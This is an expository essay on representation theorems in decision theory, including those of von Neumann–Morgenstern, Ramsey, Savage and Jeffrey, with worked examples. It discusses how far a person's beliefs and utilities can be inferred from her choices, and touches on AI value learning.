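# Representation theorems, probabilistic models of the mind, and the inference of human values

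## What a representation theorem claims

A representation theorem in decision theory proves that if a person's ranking of a set of options meets certain conditions, called axioms, then an observer can assign each option a value so that higher-ranked options always have higher values. In the best-known theorems, an option's value is an average of how much the person wants each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is.

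Such results attract interest because rankings show up in behaviour, while wants and beliefs do not. An observer can see a commuter take the bus, but not how much she dislikes crowds or how likely she thinks it is that the train will be late. Watching her closely enough would be a way to find out what she thinks and cares about if her choices determined the numbers and the numbers stood for real beliefs and desires, but both conditions are contentious.

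### Preferences, utilities and credences

A *preference relation* is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses or would choose. A ≼ B means that the person ranks B at least as high as A. She strictly prefers B, written A ≺ B, when A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold.

Theorists disagree about what a preference is. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify it with choice, or with a disposition to choose, so they link choices to preferences by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another. This judgement explains the choice and can therefore fail to match it, so inferring preferences from choices can go wrong.

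A *utility function*, u, assigns numbers to outcomes so that better-liked outcomes get higher numbers. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1: a commuter who is certain that the train will be late has credence 1 in its being late, and one who thinks it as likely as not has credence 0.5. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

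EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

An option with a 0.2 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.8 chance of an outcome worth 5 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. The probabilities may be publicly known chances, as with dice, or the person's own credences.

### Existence and uniqueness

A typical representation theorem has two halves. The existence half states that if preferences obey the axioms, at least one utility function fits them. The uniqueness half states how many others fit. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) describe such a theorem as an equivalence between a decision rule stated in theoretical terms, such as "utility", and conditions on data that somebody could in principle observe.

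The simplest case involves a finite set of options and no chance. A utility function fits a person's ranking of the options exactly when the ranking is complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). This is the existence part of the theorem, and it is unsurprising, since options ranked without gaps or loops can be numbered in order. The uniqueness part is very weak, because the numbers represent only the order. If a person likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 fit, and so do 1000, 1 and 0.

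Utilities that represent only the order of preferences can't be meaningfully averaged, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One gamble is a fair coin flip between prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another is a fair coin flip between prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only the order matters, the top prize could just as well have a utility of 10, which raises the second average to 5 and makes the second gamble look better. Expected utility therefore needs a scale on which the distances between outcomes are meaningful.

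### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A mathematician and an economist supplied that scale: John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their device was to have the person rank lotteries as well as plain outcomes. A lottery is an option that yields its prizes with stated probabilities. Write pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise B, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. Textbooks now usually give four axioms:

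- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The person can compare everything with everything.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≼ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.

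The last axiom needs its "if and only if". The Encyclopedia's entry states independence in only one direction, from the plain options to the mixtures, which is too weak. For example, a person who faces lotteries with two prizes might care only whether she has some chance of the better one, not how large the chance is. She satisfies the one-way version and the other three axioms, but no expected utility function fits her preferences.

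Continuity is the axiom people tend to resist when they first meet it. It implies that a person would accept some small enough chance of death for ten dollars. Many people deny that they would. The standard reply is that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the prizes such that L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M). Any other function with this property has the form a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

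The list relies on two assumptions. The first is that the person ranks every mixture of the lotteries she already ranks, however odd. The second is that only the final odds matter to her, so a lottery whose prize is a ticket in another lottery counts as the same thing as a single draw with the combined probabilities. The 1944 book words its axioms differently from the modern four and includes the second assumption as one of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that this axiom nearly rules out a taste for gambling as such. They asked whether they had begged the question, and answered that they had "practically defined" utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". This leaves open whether utility in that sense is what anyone ordinarily means by wanting something.

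### Measuring a utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also used these drinks as an example. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. We can set u(tea) = 1 and u(milk) = 0. To find u(coffee), we offer her a choice between a cup of coffee and a lottery that gives her either tea or milk. If she prefers the coffee when the odds are even, then u(coffee) is greater than 0.5. We then raise the chance of tea until she is indifferent. If that happens at 0.7, then u(coffee) = 0.7, because the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and she finds the coffee exactly as good. Continuity guarantees that such a point exists.

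So far this only gives a number to coffee, but under the axioms the same number must also predict her other choices. Suppose she is offered a coin toss between coffee and milk. By independence, she can swap the coffee for its equivalent, a 0.7 chance of tea and otherwise milk, without changing how she ranks the gamble. This gives her tea with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and otherwise milk. Every lottery over the three drinks is equivalent in this way to some chance of tea and otherwise milk, and that chance is its expected utility. The axioms also imply that she prefers a greater chance of tea to a smaller one, so she must prefer the coin toss to a 0.3 chance of tea and otherwise milk. If she does not, she has broken an axiom, and no utility function fits her choices.

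One number per outcome, three here, encodes the person's preferences among all of the uncountably many lotteries over those outcomes. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, singles this out as the interesting part of the theorem.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If milk is at 1 and tea at 5 instead, coffee is at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, and the new function is 4u + 1. In general, replacing u with a·u + b changes the expected utility of every lottery from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. If a is positive, the lotteries keep their order, so both functions fit the same choices among them. Squaring the original utilities keeps the order of the drinks but gives coffee 0.49, while the matching lottery stays at 0.7, so the two are no longer equal. Every permitted rescaling preserves the ratios of the distances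 between utilities, so coffee is always seven tenths of the way from milk to tea.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the measurement of utility with the history of measuring temperature. When people could tell only which of two bodies was warmer, they could represent temperature with any numbers that kept the bodies in the right order. Thermometers then fixed the scale except for its zero and unit, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit can both be right. Preferences over lotteries fix the utility scale to the same extent, leaving only its zero and unit to be chosen.

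Two people may rank every lottery over the drinks identically even though one is ecstatic about tea and the other finds it the least bad of a poor selection. Because the theorem doesn't fix a zero or a unit for utility, the utilities it assigns don't show this difference. The theorem therefore doesn't justify adding one person's utilities to another's, or concluding that tea would do the first person more good than the second.

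It also doesn't describe belief. The probabilities are given as part of the lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be long-run frequencies. They remarked that anyone who disliked this could axiomatise preference and probability together. The statistician Leonard Savage did so in 1954, with a theorem that derives both credences and utilities from preferences.

### Three uses

*Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Lara Buchak, distinguishes descriptive, normative and interpretive uses of these theorems. She illustrates the difference with a man who generally carries an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain. One day he is almost certain that it will rain, but he leaves the umbrella at home.

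A descriptive theorist wants a model that predicts what people do. If lapses like this one recur in a pattern, she will build the pattern into the model and drop expected utility if the two conflict. The theorem helps her see which axiom the data violate, but it cannot make the model fit better, because the axioms restate the same theory. As Gilboa and colleagues point out, if 78% of the people in a data set choose consistently with utility maximisation, then 78% choose consistently with the equivalent axioms.

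Normative theorists ask what the man ought to prefer. Maximising expected utility sounds like an odd thing to ask of anybody, but the theorem lets them argue for it by defending the axioms. One axiom, that people should not rank things in a circle, sounds reasonable and has a well-known argument behind it. Someone who has A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a little to swap C for A ends up where she began with less money. If each axiom can be defended in some such way, the defence carries over to the maximising rule.

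The interpretive theorist wants to know what the man believes and wants. From the pattern of his choices, she concludes that he somewhat dislikes carrying the umbrella and dislikes getting wet much more. She attributes the occasional choice that doesn't fit to carelessness. Buchak's method is to find the preferences closest to his actual ones that obey the axioms, and infer his beliefs and desires from them. This works when lapses are few and scattered. If a person's choices change with how someone presents the options, there may be no stable beliefs and desires to find, and Buchak grants that such evidence would undermine the interpretive project.

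Inferring human values is an interpretive use of the theorem, and the most demanding one. It requires u and the credences to describe something real about the person, whereas a model that only predicts choices can treat u as a convenience. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls the view that they are psychologically real "mentalistic", and the view that they merely represent preferences "behaviouristic". The theorem cannot settle which view is right, since it proves only that the person can be represented as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, illustrate this with a cash machine, which can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. Inferring the person's state of mind from the representation therefore requires a further premise.

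### From choices to values

One candidate for that premise is the psychological claim that the mind works with probabilities. People hold something like credences, which obey the rules of probability (a person's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1). They revise them on new evidence by Bayes's rule, which shifts credence towards the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely. Some versions of the claim say that the brain carries out these calculations, while weaker ones say only that people's judgements come out roughly as if it did. If some version is true, an interpreter has a reason apart from the theorem to treat the probabilities in the representation as beliefs. That would not be enough reason to trust the utilities. Meacham and Weisberg describe decision theory, taken as psychology, as making two claims, that people have probabilistic degrees of belief and that they act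 so as to maximise expected utility. The first may be true of someone who acts on impulse, even though the second is not.

Much of the recent demand for this kind of inference comes from artificial intelligence. Developers want AI systems to act on what people care about, but nobody knows how to write that down in full. So researchers try to have the system infer a utility function from behaviour, such as which of two answers a person picks or which route a driver takes. Inferring it from sequences of actions is called inverse reinforcement learning. A utility function is attractive because the system can use it to work out what a person would prefer in situations where no one has seen her choose.

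The observer has only a record that the commuter took the bus on most mornings. To infer a preference relation from this, he must assume that she was not acting from habit or by mistake, and he must fill in many comparisons that she never faced. The theorems require a complete ranking, which data never supply. Drawing on the economist Alfred Marshall's line of thought, Gilboa and colleagues point out that no one will ever observe what households buy when a car costs $10 and a gallon of gasoline costs $5,000.

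Inferring her beliefs and utilities from her preferences is harder, because different combinations of the two can produce the same preferences. She might avoid a train because she expects it to be late, though she likes trains, or because she can't stand the crowd, though she expects it to be on time. An observer who has to act on her behalf needs to know which explanation is right, because news that the trains are now punctual should change his plans for her only in the first case.

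Even a correct utility may not be a value. Utility in the theorem's sense covers whatever moved the choice, including temptation and passing moods. Meacham and Weisberg object that such an inclusive utility function is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". By that measure, a dieter who eats the cake has a higher utility for cake than for abstaining. He might well say that he values his health more and that he failed to act on that value when he ate the cake.

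## How Ramsey and Savage derive beliefs and utilities from choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but most real options do not, so an observer has to infer a person's beliefs along with her utilities. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had already worked out in 1926 how to measure both together, though he only sketched the proof. Savage gave a full proof of his own theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Ramsey finds the utilities first and uses them to measure degrees of belief, while Savage works in the opposite order.

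### Ramsey's method

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey proposed to measure the strength of a belief by how far the person would act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted, which are often the things they believe most firmly. The traditional way to measure how far someone would act on a belief is to offer them bets and see what odds they accept. Ramsey thought this method was sound but inexact, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy betting and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion.

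Ramsey's own example measures a belief without betting. A traveller at a crossroads takes the road she thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. How far she would go out of her way to ask depends on how confident she is. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 10 units more to her than reaching the wrong one, and the inconvenience of the longest detour she would make is 2 units. If p is her credence that she is already on the right road, asking gains her 10 units with probability 1 − p. At the longest detour she would accept, the expected gain equals the inconvenience, so 10(1 − p) = 2 and p = 0.8.

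An observer must already know the utilities to do this calculation. But measuring utilities with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, requires knowing the probabilities. Ramsey avoided this circularity by finding one credence that an observer can establish without knowing the size of any utility.

He called a proposition "ethically neutral" if the person does not care, for its own sake, whether it is true. For most people, the way a coin lands is neutral. Suppose she prefers tea to milk, and we offer her two gambles: tea if heads and milk if tails, or milk if heads and tea if tails. If she is indifferent between them, and p is her credence in heads, then

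p·u(tea) + (1 − p)·u(milk) = p·u(milk) + (1 − p)·u(tea)

This rearranges to (2p − 1)(u(tea) − u(milk)) = 0. She prefers tea, so the second factor is not zero, and p must be 0.5.

The test would fail with a proposition she cared about. Suppose the proposition is that her football team wins, and a win would leave her too excited to mind what she drank. She would then prefer the gamble that gives her tea after a defeat, even if she thought a win and a defeat equally likely.

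Once we have found an even-odds proposition, we can ask her to rank gambles whose probabilities we know. We set the utility of her best outcome at 100 and her worst at 0. An outcome she finds exactly as good as "the best if heads, the worst if tails" then has a utility of 50, an outcome as good as a toss between that one and the best has a utility of 75, and so on. Ramsey's general procedure compares gaps in utility. If she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D.

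Her utilities then determine her other credences. Suppose she is indifferent between an outcome worth 60 and a gamble that gives her an outcome worth 100 if it rains and one worth 0 if it does not. If p is her credence in rain, then 100p + 0(1 − p) = 60, so p = 0.6. In general, p is the difference in utility between the certain outcome and the worse outcome of the gamble, divided by the difference between the better outcome and the worse one.

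The formula uses units of utility, which may not be proportional to money. If she is indifferent between £60 and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.6 only if £60 has 60% of the utility of £100 for her. If £60 has 75% of the utility of £100, the same indifference implies a credence of 0.75. The formula also gives the wrong credence if her utilities are state-dependent, meaning that the same prize has a different utility for her in the rain than in dry weather.

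Ramsey's derivation of expected utility starts from assumptions about belief and action. His formula gives the weight 1 − p to the case of no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out that this presupposes that a person's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Ramsey also assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He described this psychology as "now universally discarded" but close to the truth in the cases that mattered to him, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful although it is false.

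Philosophers have also doubted whether ethically neutral propositions exist. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, proves a theorem in Ramsey's style that does not require them.

### Savage's axioms

Savage separated the things a person is uncertain about from the things she wants. A *state* settles everything relevant that she is uncertain about and cannot control, and an *event*, such as rain, is a set of states. An *outcome* is what she ends up with. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state, so going for a stroll without an umbrella is the act that gives a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. Her preference relation ranks acts, and Savage placed seven conditions on it:

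- P1, ordering: she can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. This rules out gaps and loops.
- P2, commonly known as the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same outcomes as each other outside some event, those shared outcomes do not affect how she ranks the two acts. This rules out preferring tea to coffee in the event of rain when both acts give her a biscuit in dry weather, but coffee to tea when both give her cake in dry weather.
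- P3, state neutrality: if two acts differ only in giving her x or y in some event that she does not consider impossible, she ranks them as she ranks x and y themselves. This rules out preferring lemonade to cocoa on hot days and cocoa to lemonade on cold ones.
- P4: which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. This rules out betting on rain rather than on heads when the prize is a cup of tea, but on heads rather than on rain when it is a holiday.
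- P5: she prefers some act to some other act. This rules out complete indifference, which would leave her choices with nothing to reveal.
- P6: if she prefers one act to another, there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them, to anything at all, would not alter her preference. This rules out an outcome so terrible that even the smallest chance of it would outweigh everything else.
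- P7: if, given some event, she ranks an act at least as high as every outcome that a second act could give her there, she ranks it at least as high as the second act given that event. The same holds with "low" in place of "high". This rules out liking a gamble more than anything it could yield, and it is needed only when there are infinitely many outcomes.

P2 has attracted the most criticism, because many people violate it. Later writers call P2 the "sure-thing principle", but according to Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Savage used the name for an informal idea that motivated both P2 and P3. The idea is that one act is better than another if it is better whatever happens.

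P5 and P6 are hard to defend as demands of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats P5 as a structural axiom, one that ensures the agent's preferences are rich enough for the theorem to hold, and P6 is another. P6 implies that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, and therefore infinitely many states. This is less extreme than it sounds, since anyone can split an event in two by asking how a coin would land, split each half by a second toss, and continue.

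If a person satisfies the axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is fixed except for its zero and unit, such that she ranks every act f by

U(f) = P(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·u(f(s₂)) + …

where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. (With infinitely many states, the sum generally becomes an integral.) Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, report the theorem's reputation as "the crowning glory of decision theory". The axioms do not even assume that she has credences.

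### How the proof works

Savage starts with bets. Suppose again that she prefers tea to milk. If she would rather have tea in event A and milk otherwise than tea in event B and milk otherwise, Savage takes her to consider A more likely than B. P4 ensures that this ranking does not depend on the prizes. P2 ensures that it stays the same when we add to both A and B an event that overlaps with neither. Probabilities also have this property, so numbers may be able to represent the ranking.

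An ordering of a few events is compatible with many sets of probabilities. If someone thinks rain is more likely than not, her credence in rain could be 0.51 or 0.99. Savage solves this by using P6 to divide the states, for every n, into 2ⁿ events that she considers equally likely. Each of these events must have probability 1/2ⁿ, and any other event can be measured by how many of them it takes to match it. *Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) presents this solution as the core of the argument.

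For example, ten tosses of a coin that she considers fair have 1,024 possible sequences, each with probability 1/1,024. Suppose she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 614 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 615 sequences than on rain. Her credence in rain then lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly 0.5996 and 0.6006. Each further toss halves the interval, and in the limit only one number is left. Much of the technical work is showing that the numbers found this way add up as probabilities should and reproduce her whole ordering.

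Once every event has a probability, every act amounts to a lottery. If rain has a probability of 0.6, a bet that gives the agent tea if it rains and milk otherwise is a 0.6 chance of tea and a 0.4 chance of milk. Savage shows that she must be indifferent between any two acts that yield the same lottery, and that some act yields each possible lottery. Her ranking of acts therefore gives a ranking of lotteries. That ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so their theorem supplies the utility function.

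The step from bets to beliefs is the philosophical part of the derivation. Savage defined finding one event more likely than another as preferring to bet on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two cases against this definition. Someone might think rain more likely than snow and still, through a failure of practical reasoning, not prefer to bet on rain. And a person who was indifferent between all outcomes would have no betting preferences, although she could surely find one thing more likely than another. P5 excludes her from the theorem, but a definition of belief ought to cover her. If betting preferences are only evidence of belief, neither case is a problem, but inferring beliefs from them then needs a defence that the theorem does not contain.

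### A shortcut through known odds

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a much easier way to derive beliefs and utilities from choices, using two kinds of chance. A roulette wheel has known odds, but a horse race has no agreed odds, so a person's credences about it are her own. In their theory, an act assigns to each state a lottery with stated probabilities. For example, an act might give her one roulette lottery if the grey horse wins and a different one if it loses.

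The wheel measures how strongly she believes something. Suppose she can choose between two bets. The first gives her tea if it rains and milk otherwise. The second gives her tea if the ball lands in one of the winning slots, out of 100, and milk otherwise. If she is indifferent between the bets when there are 60 winning slots, her credence in rain is 0.6. The theory doesn't require anyone to construct thousands of equally likely events, and it works with as few as two states, rain and no rain, whereas Savage's requires infinitely many.

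This makes the proof shorter. Acts that give the same lottery in every state are ordinary lotteries, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives u. Any other act can then be written as a list of expected utilities, one for each state. The independence axiom, applied to mixtures of acts, implies that the value of this list is a weighted sum of its entries. By a further axiom, monotonicity, an act is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state, so the weights can't be negative. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are her credences.

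The theory is meant to derive a person's beliefs from her choices, but it has to assume that she accepts the wheel's stated odds and acts on them. Monotonicity, like P3, also requires her to rank lotteries the same way in every state.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's ranking has to cover every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. With 3 outcomes and 10 states there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acts, and P6 requires infinitely many states. Some of these acts are also implausible. If "miserable wet stroll" is an outcome, one of the acts produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, gives a more extreme example, an act that brings about nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. No one has ever chosen or rejected this act, and the person whose beliefs we want to know may be certain that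 nothing could have those effects.

The more carefully an analyst describes what a person cares about, the greater the number of contradictory acts the person must rank. Someone who likes lemonade only in hot weather violates P3, unless we replace the outcome "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather". But she must then rank an act that gives her "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold.

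Ramsey's method has a milder version of the same problem. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls his gambles "conditional prospects", such as the prospect that it will rain tomorrow if it is hot today and snow tomorrow if it is not. A person may be able to say how much she would like that prospect, but no one can offer it to her as a real choice.

Later work has reduced these demands but not removed them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 with only two constant acts (acts that give the same outcome in every state). Richard Bradley had dropped the requirement to rank every function in 2007, but he had to add other structure to the options.

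In Savage's framework, the analyst also has to know some of the person's beliefs before he can measure the rest. P2 is plausible only if she thinks the states are independent of what she does. If a smoker is deciding whether to quit, for example, "lives to 80" can't be a state, because she thinks quitting would make it more likely. Instead, the analyst has to use something like how strongly her body tends to react to smoke. To choose such a state, he must already know which events she thinks her choice could influence.

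### Why Jeffrey's theory leaves more undecided

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in 1965 that avoids the impossible acts, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out the representation theorem for it. The person ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take the train", and leaves out any that she considers impossible. The utility of a proposition is the average of the utilities of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

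U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Two of the axioms are distinctive. Under *Averaging*, "A or B" ranks between A and B in her ordering, or level with both if they are level. *Impartiality* relies on a test for equal likelihood. Suppose A and B are equally good. If "A or C" and "B or C" are also equally good, for some C that is better or worse than A and B, then A and B must be equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every such C. Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replies that Savage's P4 is no better justified, because the reason for accepting either axiom's test of likelihood comes from expected utility theory, which the axioms are supposed to support.

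The theorem gives a probability function and a utility function, but it doesn't fix them nearly as tightly as Savage's does. Set the utility of a certain truth at 0, as Broome does. We may then multiply the credence of every proposition by 1 + cU, where U is its utility, and replace U with aU/(1 + cU), for any positive a and any c that keeps all the credences positive. The ranking stays the same. With a = 1.75 and c = 0.25, for example, the same preferences about tomorrow's weather have these two descriptions:

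| Proposition | Credence, first version | Utility, first version | Credence, second version | Utility, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.4 | 3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Warm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| Cold | 0.5 | −1 | 0.375 | −2.33 |
| Rain | 0.6 | −2 | 0.3 | −7 |

In the first version she expects rain and rather dislikes it, while in the second she expects a dry day and dreads rain. Both versions rank the four propositions in the same order. They also agree on the order of all the other propositions in her ranking, provided that none has a utility of −4 or lower in the first version. So her preferences don't even determine whether she thinks rain is more likely than not.

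In Savage's framework, the analyst could tell the two versions apart by offering her the same prize on either rain or dry weather. She would choose rain if the first version were right and dry weather if the second were. Jeffrey's theory doesn't let the analyst attach arbitrary prizes to events. Broome's example of an excluded gamble is one in which fine weather tomorrow depends on a coin toss. In Jeffrey's theory, she ranks propositions given the probabilities and causal connections she thinks they have. This means she doesn't have to consider absurd gambles, but the analyst can't use them to learn about her beliefs.

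Uniqueness still holds if her utilities have no upper or lower bound, but Broome finds it unclear what in a person's preferences would make them unbounded. James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, would restore uniqueness by adding conditions on which propositions she finds more likely, treated as separate facts about her. He thinks the non-unique result is correct for preferences alone, since reasonable conditions on preference should not be enough to determine a person's beliefs. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* also takes confidence as a separate input, and shows that finite rankings of preference and confidence can, under suitable conditions, jointly determine a unique probability function. Under either proposal, an observer has to learn about beliefs from something other than preferences, perhaps by asking.

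Jeffrey's preferences are also further from choice than Savage's. Nobody can choose dry weather, so a person's ranking of "dry" above "rain" has to come from what they would be glad to learn. Even when people can choose, what they would be glad to learn they will do may differ from what they choose. Broome describes a game in which you and your twin each act nice or nasty. You each get 5 if both of you are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You think so alike that your being nice would be good evidence that your twin will be too. Learning that you will be nice would therefore be better news than learning that you will be nasty, and Jeffrey's theory ranks it higher. But whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty, so most people think a self-interested player should be nasty. Broome concludes that the theory works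 better as an account of what is good for you than of what you should choose. This gives an observer who sees only your choices a reason to be careful about inferring Jeffrey's ranking from them.

### Learning from a finite number of choices

Savage's uniqueness result assumes that the observer has the complete ranking, but real data are finite. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* follows Ramsey's strategy with a finite set of options. It objects to the usual idealisation of infinite sets, arguing that physicists can justify it by the precision of their measurements, while no one had yet shown that the theory of choice could be used to measure anything so precisely.

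*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that the uniqueness of a utility function does not by itself guarantee that estimates will approach it as an experiment gets longer. Suppose that the true utilities of tea, coffee and milk are 1, 0.7 and 0. An analyst who divides them by 10 and adds 1 gets 1.1, 1.07 and 1, which represent the same preferences. So do 1.001, 1.0007 and 1, which he gets if he divides by 1,000 instead. If he divides by a larger number each time he collects more data, each of his estimates fits every choice perfectly, but the estimates approach a function that gives all three drinks a utility of 1, which describes a person who is indifferent among them.

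Fixing the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 prevents this failure. Chambers and colleagues do this. They also assume finitely many states and, following Anscombe and Aumann, restrict the options to acts whose outcomes are lotteries over sums of money. The observer then knows the direction of some preferences in advance, because an act should be at least as good as another if it offers better chances of more money in every state.

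In the experiment, a person compares two acts at a time. The acts come from an infinite list that includes acts arbitrarily close to every possible act, and every pair on the list eventually comes up. Suppose that her preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes in the acts don't reverse a strict preference, and that she never prefers an act that is worse in every state. After each choice, the analyst picks any preference relation with these two properties that reproduces all her answers so far, including ties. Chambers and colleagues prove that, for a suitable list, his picks converge to her true preferences no matter which relations he picks along the way. If she maximises expected utility and he fits models of that kind, his estimates of her credences and her utility for money also converge to the true ones. The result also covers several rival theories of choice, including one in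 which a person considers a set of probability functions and judges each act by the one least favourable to it.

They also study a different setting, in which each option is a bundle of d quantities and the person sometimes chooses wrongly. For every pair of options, she must be more likely, by some minimum margin, to choose the one she prefers. The analyst picks the utility function that agrees with as many of her choices as possible. Under either of two further restrictions on her preferences, his estimate converges to the truth, and the paper gives a bound on the error after n choices. Under the more favourable restriction, the bound falls in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), so with three quantities the analyst needs 64 times as many choices to halve it, compared with 4,096 times as many under the other restriction.

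The utility function in this second result assigns a single number to each bundle, so it does not by itself separate credences from utilities. The condition on mistakes allows her to be careless, even much more careless about some pairs than others, but if she gets any kind of choice wrong more often than right, more data of that kind will mislead the analyst.

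## Why a person's choices can fit many beliefs and desires

Suppose an observer knows how a person ranks every possible act, and her ranking satisfies all of Savage's axioms. Savage's theorem then gives him exactly one probability for rain, say 0.6. That probability is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility for her whatever the weather and that she chooses by maximising expected utility. If we drop either assumption, other beliefs fit her choices equally well, so the observer can't conclude from her choices alone that she is 60% confident of rain.

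### Utilities that depend on the state

Take a bet that gives her a prize with utility x if it rains and one with utility y if it is dry. If her credence in rain is 0.6, its expected utility is 0.6x + 0.4y. Now describe her differently. Her credence in rain is 0.75, and every prize is worth 0.8 times as much to her when it rains and 1.6 times as much when it is dry. The expected utility of the bet is then

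0.75 × 0.8x + 0.25 × 1.6y = 0.6x + 0.4y

The two descriptions give the same value for every x and y, so they imply the same choices among all the bets she could face. For example, under the first description she is indifferent between a sure 60 and a bet that pays 100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She is also indifferent under the second. The bet is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60, and the sure prize is worth 48 in the rain and 96 in dry weather, which averages 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 96 = 60.

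Credences other than 0.75 also fit her bets. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that a credence p in some state can be replaced with a credence c by multiplying all utilities in that state by p/c. The new credences can take any values that add up to 1 and are above zero wherever the old ones were. For example, a credence of 0.2 in rain fits if her utilities are multiplied by 3 when it rains and by 0.5 when it doesn't, so we can't even tell from her bets whether she thinks rain is more likely than not.

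Savage's uniqueness result therefore rests on the convention that an outcome has the same utility in every state. His axiom P3 doesn't guarantee this. P3 requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state, so if she prefers tea to milk in the rain, she must also prefer it in dry weather, but not necessarily by the same amount. Multiplying by 0.8 and 1.6 doesn't change the order of the drinks, so the second description is compatible with P3. It is also compatible with all the other axioms, since it describes the same preferences. The economist Edi Karni has long stressed this difference between state-independent preferences and state-independent utilities.

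The convention doesn't select a single description of a person's beliefs and desires, as the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In their example, a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state, in the second or in the third. If a dollar has the same utility in every state, her credence in each state is 1/3. But she is also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third, because these prizes are worth a dollar in their respective states. If the yen has constant utility instead, and utility is proportional to money for such small sums, her credences are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. An analyst would therefore attribute different beliefs to her depending on which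 currency he used to describe the prizes.

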